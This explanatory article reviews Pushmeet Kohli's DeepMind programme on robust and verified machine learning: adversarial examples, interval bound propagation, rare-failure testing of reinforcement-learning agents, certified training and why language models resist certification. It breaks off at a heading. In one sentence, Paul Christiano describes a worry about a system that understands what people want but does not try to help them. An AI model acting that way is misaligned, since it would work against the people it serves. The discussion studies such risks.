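# Pushmeet Kohli's robust and verified AI agenda: what held up

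## What did Kohli's group at DeepMind set out to do?

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist who joined the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2017 after nearly eleven years at Microsoft, where he became a director of research. He soon set up a DeepMind team on the safety of machine learning systems close to deployment, according to TIME's *Pushmeet Kohli* profile, and by 2019 he was also running the laboratory's science programme. He is now Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and a vice president of Google DeepMind, according to Google's *Pushmeet Kohli* author page.

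Kohli's robustness work is less well known than AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that the science programme produced. It aimed to specify what a neural network must do and then check that it does it, as engineers do with safety-critical software. In a podcast interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli described his early exposure to this approach during an undergraduate internship with Microsoft's formal methods researchers, who prove mathematically that programs behave as intended.

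### Bugs, specifications and adversarial examples

In March 2019 the group published its programme as a blog post, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019). The post borrowed its definition of a bug from programming, where a bug is any behaviour that departs from the system's specification. A specification is a precise statement of what a system's outputs must satisfy for every input in a given set. Machine learning developers mostly work without one. They train a model on one collection of examples, test it on another and report the average score, which can be good even when the model's worst-case behaviour is terrible.

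The best-studied worst case is the adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. Kohli and colleagues used a photograph of a three-toed sloth, which a classifier labelled correctly with more than 99% confidence. After they added calculated noise of at most 0.0078 per pixel, the same classifier labelled it a race car, also with more than 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, too little for a person to notice.

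To turn this into a specification, researchers choose a radius, written epsilon (ε), and require the answer to stay the same for every altered image within it. A change that respects the limit is a norm-bounded perturbation, a norm being a mathematical measure of size. Two norms recur in this literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, which is how the sloth's 0.0078 is measured. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance over all pixel values together, so it permits a big change to a few pixels if the rest hardly move. For a classifier *f* and an image *x* with correct label *y*, the L-infinity version is:

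$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

One way to check such a statement is to attack it by searching for an altered image inside the radius that changes the model's answer. Finding one disproves the statement, but a failed search is only weak evidence for it, because a better search might have succeeded. A model's empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried, so it can overstate the model's robustness but not understate it. Kohli and colleagues noted that many models that looked robust under weak attacks scored essentially zero under strong ones.

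The other way is to prove that the network meets the specification. A verifier computes an outer limit on the network's possible outputs over the whole set of inputs. If everything within that limit meets the specification, no attack using those inputs can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with such a guarantee. Unlike testing with attacks, it can underestimate robustness, because a loose limit can leave a safe image without a certificate. If an attack breaks 40 of 100 images and a verifier certifies 35, the true number of robust images is between 35 and 60. Better attacks and tighter proofs both narrow that range.

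The group's own verifier was sound, meaning it never certified a false property, but incomplete, meaning it could not settle every case. It treated verification as an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to find the largest possible violation of the specification. It then used duality, a standard technique that replaces a hard maximisation with an easier problem whose answer is never smaller. If the easier problem's answer shows no violation, the specification holds. Otherwise, the result doesn't establish whether there is a real violation or the bound is just too loose.

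Kohli gave Wiblin and Harris a more everyday analogy. A room contains infinitely many points, but four walls, a floor and a ceiling bound them all. Testing a network on every altered image one at a time would use up the computing power of the universe, even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Passing the bounds on the set of images through the network, instead of each image, makes the problem tractable.

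### The seven aims

Kohli and colleagues posed three technical problems for the field. The first was to find inputs on which a model violates its specification, and to do so efficiently by searching for the worst case instead of sampling typical ones. The second was to train models that meet their specifications, because a standard algorithm can produce a model that violates a desirable specification however much data it gets. One remedy is adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst altered inputs that an attack can find but does not prove that the model is robust. The group had also trained networks against a computed bound using interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network. The third problem was to prove that a model complies with its specification for all possible inputs, and the group admitted that formal verification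 methods did not easily scale to modern deep learning.

They closed with four directions in which they hoped to see progress:

- **Learned evaluators and verifiers.** As AI systems grow more complex, people will find it harder to design good tests and proofs by hand, so AI should help to build them.
- **Public tools.** Working engineers need easy ways to see how a system might fail before it does harm, which calls for some standardisation.
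- **A wider range of adversarial examples.** Small changes to images had been a good testbed, and the group wanted to move on to properties that matter directly in the real world.
- **Learned specifications.** Correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, so systems should start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from feedback.

Most of this programme assumes that a specification is available. With the last item, the group conceded that one may not be available for capable agents in messy environments.

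### Searching for rare failures

The testing work extended well beyond images to reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which Kohli co-authored, started from the fact that a tester who samples at random needs at least N runs to be confident that an agent fails less than once in N runs. A car company for which one at-fault crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving would therefore have to drive at least 100 million test miles before it knew whether to release the car.

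The group used two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a racing car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. In the other, an agent kept a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose, and failure meant falling over. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Someone who tested it for as many episodes as it had trained would still have had more than a 5% chance of seeing no falls.

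Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, so that they could test the agent on those. Because a good agent supplies almost no failures to learn from, they used earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed far more often and whose failures the training process had already logged. The predictor took in the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and estimated the probability of failure. The search then drew 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 random poses), ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The search used only the ranking of the predicted probabilities, so their actual values could be badly wrong without affecting it.

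| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to first failure, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
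| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first four rows give the median case among five agents per task. In its blog post, the group said the search cut the time needed from days to minutes, which fits the humanoid result if we exclude the 70 minutes spent training the predictor. Including training time, the search was 61 times faster than random testing on the humanoid and 27 times faster on the driving task.

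The last two rows concern a harder job. One failure proves that an agent can fail; it does not reveal how often. Testing only the risky cases would exaggerate the rate, so the authors used importance sampling, which oversamples those cases and then corrects for having done so:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

Here *c* is 1 if the agent fails on starting condition *x* and 0 otherwise, *p* is how often that condition comes up in ordinary operation, and *q* is how often the tester chose it. The authors showed that the estimate varies least when *q* is proportional to *p* times the square root of the true failure probability, and they used the predictor's guess in place of that probability. If the predictor is poor, more runs are needed, but the estimate is still right on average as long as the predictor never gives zero risk to a case that can fail. The table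 shows how many runs are needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

A further experiment looked at how to choose which model to ship. The researchers took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave a developer no reason to prefer one of those to another. Testing with the predictor ruled out the weak versions and selected one more than three times as robust. The last version was not reliably the best, because the failure rate rose and fell during training.

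The method depends on a finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues said plainly that the method is insufficient when this assumption is false, and that this kind of testing gives no guarantees. They also worked only in simulators, where extra trials are easy to run and nobody has to judge whether the car crashed.

The group's second search method needed no record of past failures. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues took agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view and match human performance on average. They then searched for maze layouts that made an agent do as badly as possible, using only its score on each candidate. The agents failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never produced such a maze,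 and the failures persisted after the researchers removed many of the walls. Mazes that defeated one agent also defeated others, including ones with quite different architectures, which suggests a gap in the training mazes rather than a quirk of one network. The mazes were legitimate instances of the task, and nobody had tampered with the agents' inputs.

### Kohli's wider views, and a reply

In the June 2019 interview, Kohli objected to the idea that safety work is a tax on AI development. He compared it to a seatbelt. A driver going one kilometre will probably arrive without one, but a driver circling the globe is more likely to finish wearing one. Kohli agreed when the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, compared safety work to bridge building, where nobody employs separate engineers to stop the bridge from falling down. On whether some capabilities research should wait for safety to catch up,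 he said only that it depends on the context.

Wiblin later put a summary of these views to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, who had skimmed the transcript. Bensinger (2019) reproduced the exchange in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. Christiano accepted that making AI systems capable and getting them to do what people want are tightly linked, but he still distinguished work that changes when things become possible from work that changes the direction of development. In his view, the average piece of AI research brings everything forward together, so almost by definition it does not change the balance between capability and alignment. He thought someone who cares about the long run should be selective and look for problems that companies will not have to solve to sell a product.

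Kohli's claim is sound as engineering, but it does not answer Christiano's point about where an extra researcher should work. The group's own results give his point some support. Ordinary training did not steadily reduce how often the humanoid fell, and reaching human-level navigation did not make an agent competent on easy mazes. Making the agents reliable in rare cases took separate, deliberate work.

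Kohli also held that near-term robustness and long-term alignment are fundamentally similar problems. DeepMind had a separate team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to solve more or less any problem, and he described the two as sister teams that shared techniques. He thought the main difference was the language needed to specify what a system should do. A system with one narrow job needs only a limited vocabulary, while an AGI would need a language broad enough for any task. Christiano drew a different distinction. He regarded communicating a goal to a machine as largely a matter of capability, and he worried about a system that fully understands what people want but is not trying to help them get it.

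The two largely agreed on the group's methods. Christiano was enthusiastic about adversarial testing, adversarial training and verification, because conventional training does nothing to rule out catastrophic failure in new situations. He pointed out that an adversary will never cover every case, and he saw verification partly as a response to that. He guessed that he was the less optimistic of the two, and put the chance of losing most of the future's value at tens of per cent.

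Wiblin asked Kohli whether anyone would be able to verify formally that advanced systems are safe. Kohli thought the more pertinent question was whether people could specify what they wanted, since "you can only verify what you can specify". He regarded proof as a very hard search problem, but of a kind that computer scientists had solved before. Checking that a model reproduces its training examples is trivial, and researchers were making progress on the difficult task of checking that its answer survives a small perturbation. Kohli had no method for going further. A verifier can compare a network with a concept written as an equation, but nobody has an equation for a cat. He gave the example of asking someone to watch for passing cars. If you explain that a car has four wheels, that person may call out when a child goes by on a four-wheeled scooter, so you add that a car is bigger and that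 people can sit inside it. This explanation relies on both people sharing the concepts involved, and Kohli regarded it as an open question whether a machine would understand them too.

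## Did certified robustness scale to large models?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) proved the most durable of the group's methods. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) worked out how to train networks with it in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, still describe it as the core of all the recent leading methods for training certifiable networks. Researchers can now certify image classifiers with two billion parameters, but these need a special design and are much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

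Gowal and colleagues showed with an example why attacks alone are not enough to establish that a network is robust. A standard attack, run for 200 search steps from each of ten starting points, failed to make a small network misclassify a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found a change to the image, within the same limit, that made the network classify it as a two.

### How interval bound propagation works

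A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. IBP describes the range of each input by a centre μ and a radius *r*. The centre passes through the layer like any ordinary input. The radii add up whatever the signs of the weights, because each input can move in either direction:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the constants, and |*W*| is *W* without its minus signs. The new limits are μ′ − *r*′ and μ′ + *r*′. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, usually comes next. Its output never falls as its input rises, so IBP just applies it to both limits. IBP repeats these steps through the network, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

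IBP computes a range of possible scores for each class. It then builds a worst case by assigning the true class its lowest score and every other class its highest. If the true class still has the highest score, no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction.

Take a network with inputs *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4 and two hidden units, *u* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *v* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂). The true class's score is *v* and its rival's is *u*, so the true class leads by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If each input can move by up to ε, the results are:

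| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0 to 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| Range of *u* | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Range of *v* | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Lead that IBP guarantees | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 |
| True smallest lead | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At ε = 0.25 the network is robust, but IBP cannot certify it. The lowest value of *v* requires a small *x*₁ and the highest value of *u* requires a large one, so they cannot occur together. IBP does not account for the input that the two units share, so it can certify robustness only up to ε = 0.2, although the true limit is 0.4.

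In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, and an ordinary network's IBP limits are usually too wide to be of use. Gowal and colleagues therefore put the worst-case scores into the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y)$$

The first term measures how well the ordinary scores *z* fit the correct label *y*. The second applies the same measure to the worst-case scores ẑ(ε), so reducing it pushes the network towards meeting the specification. Training was unstable if both terms applied in full from the start. The group began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lowered κ to one half and raised ε to its target. The network adapted as ε grew, and its IBP bounds became tight.

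### Certified training since 2018

The 2018 paper reported verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Gowal and colleagues cut the best verified error for a single network from 78.22% to 67.96% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. They also trained what they called the first provably robust model on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its verified error at a radius of 1/255 was 93.87%, which is poor but better than the 99.9% a classifier would score by giving every picture the same label.

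Later researchers found that pure IBP training makes the limits tight but restricts a network so much that its ordinary accuracy falls sharply. The true worst-case loss lies between the loss on the worst input an attack can find, which is too low, and the IBP loss, which is too high. Newer methods train on a blend of the two. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) gave the IBP loss a weight of only 1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 50% at 8/255.

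De Palma's method, CC-Dist, and AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, both add a teacher, a network made resistant to attacks by adversarial training but with no proof of that resistance. CC-Dist trains the certifiable network to imitate the teacher's internal activity just before the last layer, while AD-CERT trains it to imitate the teacher's output probabilities. The table gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets where the papers report it. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

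| Test and L-infinity radius | IBP (2018) | CC-Dist (February 2026) | AD-CERT (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | – | 64.4% (81.6%) | 65.1% (79.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.0% | 35.1% (55.2%) | 35.8% (53.7%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | – | 27.6% (43.9%) | 28.2% (40.1%) |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 6.1% (16.0%) | 14.1% (28.6%) | – |

Certified accuracy on the shrunken ImageNet more than doubled, from a very low start. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, it rose by less than four percentage points in over seven years. The best result at that radius, 40.39%, comes from SortNet, a 2022 design built from distance functions instead of ordinary layers. SortNet does worse than the newer methods at smaller radii. De Palma notes that researchers in this field commonly tune settings on the same images they report results for, so accuracy on new images could be a little lower.

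The networks hardly grew either. Both 2026 papers used a seven-layer convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The largest of the group's three CIFAR-10 networks in 2018 also had seven layers, with 17 million parameters. Checking is slow even at this size. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image, and checking the shrunken ImageNet took roughly 12 days.

Networks still need to be trained for verification. De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher for radius 8/255 was 23 points more accurate than its student on unaltered images and was also harder to attack, but the verifier could not certify it on any of the first 500 test images.

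IBP's limits are the loosest, yet they train the best networks, partly because they change smoothly as the weights change. Tighter methods often enclose each ReLU between straight lines and may switch lines when a weight moves slightly, which makes the loss jump. Training follows the slope of the loss, so jumps mislead it. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues for this explanation. They also cite Mao and colleagues, who showed that IBP training, unlike other methods, makes a network's limits tighter as they pass from layer to layer.

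The rule has exceptions. In De Palma's comparison of published results, CROWN-IBP, which mixes tighter bounds into IBP training, certified a smaller share of test images than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 but a larger share on TinyImageNet (22.1% against 19.8%) and on downscaled ImageNet.

### Tighter verifiers

Kohli's group had worked on tighter proofs before it turned to IBP. With the dual verifier outlined in the previous section, any candidate solution to the easier problem gives a valid limit, so the group could train a second network to propose solutions. A bad proposal would make the limit looser but never false. Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite relaxation, which tracks how pairs of units vary together and so retains some of the information that IBP discards. The computation it requires increases quickly as networks grow, and Kohli's group later co-wrote a version designed to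 need less memory. Gowal and colleagues concluded that a network trained with IBP did not need such methods to reach tight limits.

Tighter methods remain useful after training, inside branch-and-bound verifiers. These split a hard case into easier ones, usually by considering separately the cases where a particular ReLU is on and where it is off. In the worked example at ε = 0.25, the unit *u* could be on or off. If it is off, *u* is zero and the true class leads by at least 0.5. If it is on, the lead is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.3. The true class leads in both cases, so the verifier can certify the input, which IBP could not. Kohli co-authored a 2020 paper on branch and bound. The verifier that Melis and colleagues used, α,β-CROWN, has won VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, several times.

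Every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so the running time of these complete verifiers is exponential in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast, though nobody has proved that one can't exist. In practice, verifiers still perform poorly on networks that were not trained to be verifiable.

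### Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A small change to the input barely alters the spread of noisy copies, so it can shift only a few votes. If the leading class wins a share *p*_A of the votes and the runner-up *p*_B, the vote cannot change within an L2 radius of

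$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a distance from its middle. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee covers the vote and not the original classifier. It is also only probabilistic, because a finite sample of copies gives an estimate of the true shares, which leaves a small chance of a false certificate.

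The method works on any classifier, but it takes a lot of compute. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used 2,000 runs of the network per image to reach 56.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14.

Lipschitz networks need only one run and give a definite guarantee. A Lipschitz bound *L* limits how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the top class leads by a margin *m*, the answer cannot change within an L2 radius of *m*/(√2 *L*). Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a valid *L*, but in an ordinary network this *L* is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero.

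The remedy is to build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. The worked example comes close to this because its weights stretch every direction equally, by √2. Its lead of 0.8 gives a certified radius of 0.8/(√2 × √2) = 0.4, which equals the distance to the nearest input where the two classes tie.

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, and most such networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, changed the training procedure so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. They also replaced convolutions with a simpler step that shifts some of the features to a neighbouring position. Their largest networks have two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they trained a separate network for each radius:

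| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had certified 14.2% at radius 1. The gain at radius 36/255 is less impressive. BRONet had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and extra computer-generated training images. LipNeXt gained another half a point without the extra images, but it needed about 23 times as many parameters. Randomized smoothing remains about 15 points ahead at nearly the same radius, but it requires 2,000 times as many runs and gives a weaker guarantee.

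LipNeXt shows that certified accuracy can rise with size. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% at radius 1. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it.

These L2 figures are not comparable with the L-infinity figures in the earlier table, because neither set of perturbations contains the other. On a 64 by 64 colour image, changing all 12,288 values by 1/255 gives an L2 distance of about 0.43, three times the 36/255 radius. But an L2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36/255 to one value, which an L-infinity limit of 1/255 forbids.

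### False certificates

A proof about a network assumes exact arithmetic and correct code, but computers round numbers and programmers make mistakes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language that lets a computer check proofs about code, and in the process found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, a model was certified robust on 98.42% of the MNIST handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, yet adversarial examples were found within that radius at an even higher rate.

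Brau and colleagues also point out that many certifiers estimate a layer's Lipschitz bound by the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore gives a bound that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this problem. They raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision numbers to save time, so the validity of its bound depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. Hu and colleagues limit the drift from orthogonality by restoring it exactly at the end of each pass through the training data. Brau and colleagues do not report a false LipNeXt certificate, but a provable guarantee ought to include a check of the software and its rounding.

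A valid certificate guarantees only that a classifier will give the same answer for every similar image, even if that answer is wrong. Testers can exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy because they know the right labels, but users of the system generally do not know them.

### Why language models remain out of reach

Large language models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. Attention multiplies the numerical representations of pieces of text together to decide how much each piece influences the others. Because the input in effect multiplies itself, the output's sensitivity can grow without limit as the input values grow, so standard attention has no Lipschitz bound over all possible inputs. A finite bound exists if the inputs stay within a fixed range, but multiplying large bounds across dozens of layers would leave a certificate that covers only tiny changes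 to the input.

Researchers have tried changing attention. One version replaces the multiplication with a squared distance, which has a bound, but the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every component of a transformer with one that has a known bound. Brau and colleagues consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification, and in October 2026 they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because it is hard to bound.

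Some recent certificates do apply to text, but with narrower guarantees. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Brau and colleagues, measured changes to a text by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Their method bounds each layer's sensitivity to such edits, then certifies in a single run that a text classifier will give the same label after any edits up to a stated number. A paraphrase that needs more edits is not covered, even if it means the same thing.

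Zargarbashi and colleagues tried to make smoothing practical for language models, where 2,000 runs per input would take too much compute. They replaced the full certificate with a test that needs fewer runs and set its strictness using a sample of ordinary inputs. In their ImageNet experiment, the test needed one run instead of 1,950, though choosing the label by vote took another 50. With this test, 56% of images passed, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

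The simpler test needs less computation than full smoothing because it guarantees less. Full smoothing gives a guarantee for each input, while the simpler test guarantees only that, on average over future inputs, at most a chosen share (5% in this experiment) will pass even though an attacker has changed the answer. The failure rate can be much higher for one kind of input, and the guarantee holds only if the inputs, before any tampering, resemble the sample used to set the test. Both methods also assume a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels. A chatbot writes open-ended text, so a developer would first have to define which of its answers count as the same.

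## How did adversarial robustness research fare after 2020, and were small perturbations too narrow a target?

Image classifiers have become more robust when tested with attacks rather than proofs. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the best empirical robust accuracy rose from just under 60% before October 2020 to about 74% in 2024. Progress then stalled, and Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the state of the art in October 2026. Later evidence mostly supports the critics who had argued that small perturbations were the wrong target.

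### Weak attacks and false confidence

Kohli's group based its warning about weak attacks partly on its own tests. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, separated a model's true adversarial risk, its average loss on the worst input within the radius, from the risk that a tester measures with one particular attack. They called the difference obscurity:

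$$\text{obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f)$$

Here *L* is the true risk of a model with weights θ, and *L̂* is the risk measured with attack *f*. High obscurity means that the model has many adversarial examples that this attack can't find.

Kohli and his three co-authors re-tested five published defences with stronger attacks:

| Defence | Test | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under stronger attacks |
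|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the image towards what a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% or less |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% or less |
| A network that removes noise | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

Of the five defences, only adversarial training had more than a little real robustness. The noise-removing network and the random resizing had taken first and second place in a competition for defences, but the attackers there did not know which defence they faced. When adversarial training was tested with a very different kind of attack, there were just 0.2% of images on which that attack succeeded and the usual one had failed. The paper called this result encouraging but far from conclusive.

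The problem went well beyond these five. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counted 18 defences that later tests had found weaker than first reported. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) as a shared guide to testing because other researchers quickly refuted most papers that proposed a defence.

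In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who worked outside DeepMind, released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy against it, so the inventor of a defence no longer chooses the test. Scores can depend heavily on the attack used. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports a model that scored 71.08% against a common attack, which would have looked like a new record by a wide margin, but 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks.

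### Adversarial training after 2020

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change δ that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack, typically using about ten search steps per image.

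Gowal, Kohli and their co-authors trained more than 150 models to find out what improves adversarial robustness. Larger networks helped, as did a smoother activation function, extra unlabelled images, a loss that balances ordinary against robust accuracy, and averaging the weights during training. Together these changes raised the record for robust accuracy by 6.35 percentage points with extra images and 3.46 without, though none was a breakthrough on its own. The researchers thought further progress might need fundamentally new techniques.

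Extra pictures made a big difference, but they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its creators withdrew because it contained offensive material. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a DeepMind paper without Kohli, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) found a substitute. They trained an image generator and an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training pictures. The generator produced new pictures, the classifier labelled them, and adversarial training used a mixture of the original and generated pictures. Even random images drawn from a crude statistical fit to each class, which look like coloured blurs, added 0.93 points. The researchers argued that robust training needs varied examples, while the usual ways of expanding a data set produce near copies of existing pictures.

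In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues took this much further by using 300 million generated images. The table gives empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Work | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best before October 2020 | none | 53.7% |
| Best before October 2020 | real | 59.5% |
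| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | none | 57.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | real | 65.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | generated | 66.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 73.7% |

The 2024 model classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. The best certified accuracy at the same perturbation radius is about 40%, so provable robustness is still far below the robustness measured in tests.

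Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more computing power could take the method. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights *N* and the number of training images *D*:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, and *E* is the loss that remains however large they get. Better generated images lower both *B* and *E*. The law was useful in practice because earlier record-holding networks had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million weights beat one with 267 million by about a point on the same training budget.

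The forecast, though, was that even with unlimited perfect data, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, about the same as human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Training the record model had taken a little over 10²¹ operations. Extrapolating over nearly nine orders of magnitude gives only a rough estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong for scale alone to look practical.

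Adding ordinary training data doesn't help much either. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They did not limit the size of the changes made to the test images, which included geometric masks, added objects, image corruptions and shifts of artistic style. The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, lowering it by ten points through data alone would take over a thousand times as many images. Larger models also tended to have larger training sets, so these trends don't cleanly separate the two effects. Some models trained on carefully chosen images were more robust than others trained on far more images.

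In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They started from random noise and altered it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. For an ordinary network, the "cat" images varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. The images that the network classifies as cats therefore span almost the whole space of images, so a picture of a dog is bound to lie close to one of them.

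A simplified model shows how strong this effect could be. If a class is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions in a space of *D*, the expected squared distance to it from a random image is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right\}^2$$

where *R* is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10 this falls from about 500 when *d* is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has the full 3,072 dimensions. Across 18 real networks, the more robust ones had classes with fewer dimensions, but even the best remained far above the human level. That is a correlation, and it doesn't establish that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust. Salvatore and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for aligning AI with human intentions, which is close to Kohli's view that near-term robustness and long-term alignment are similar problems.

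### The case against norm-bounded perturbations

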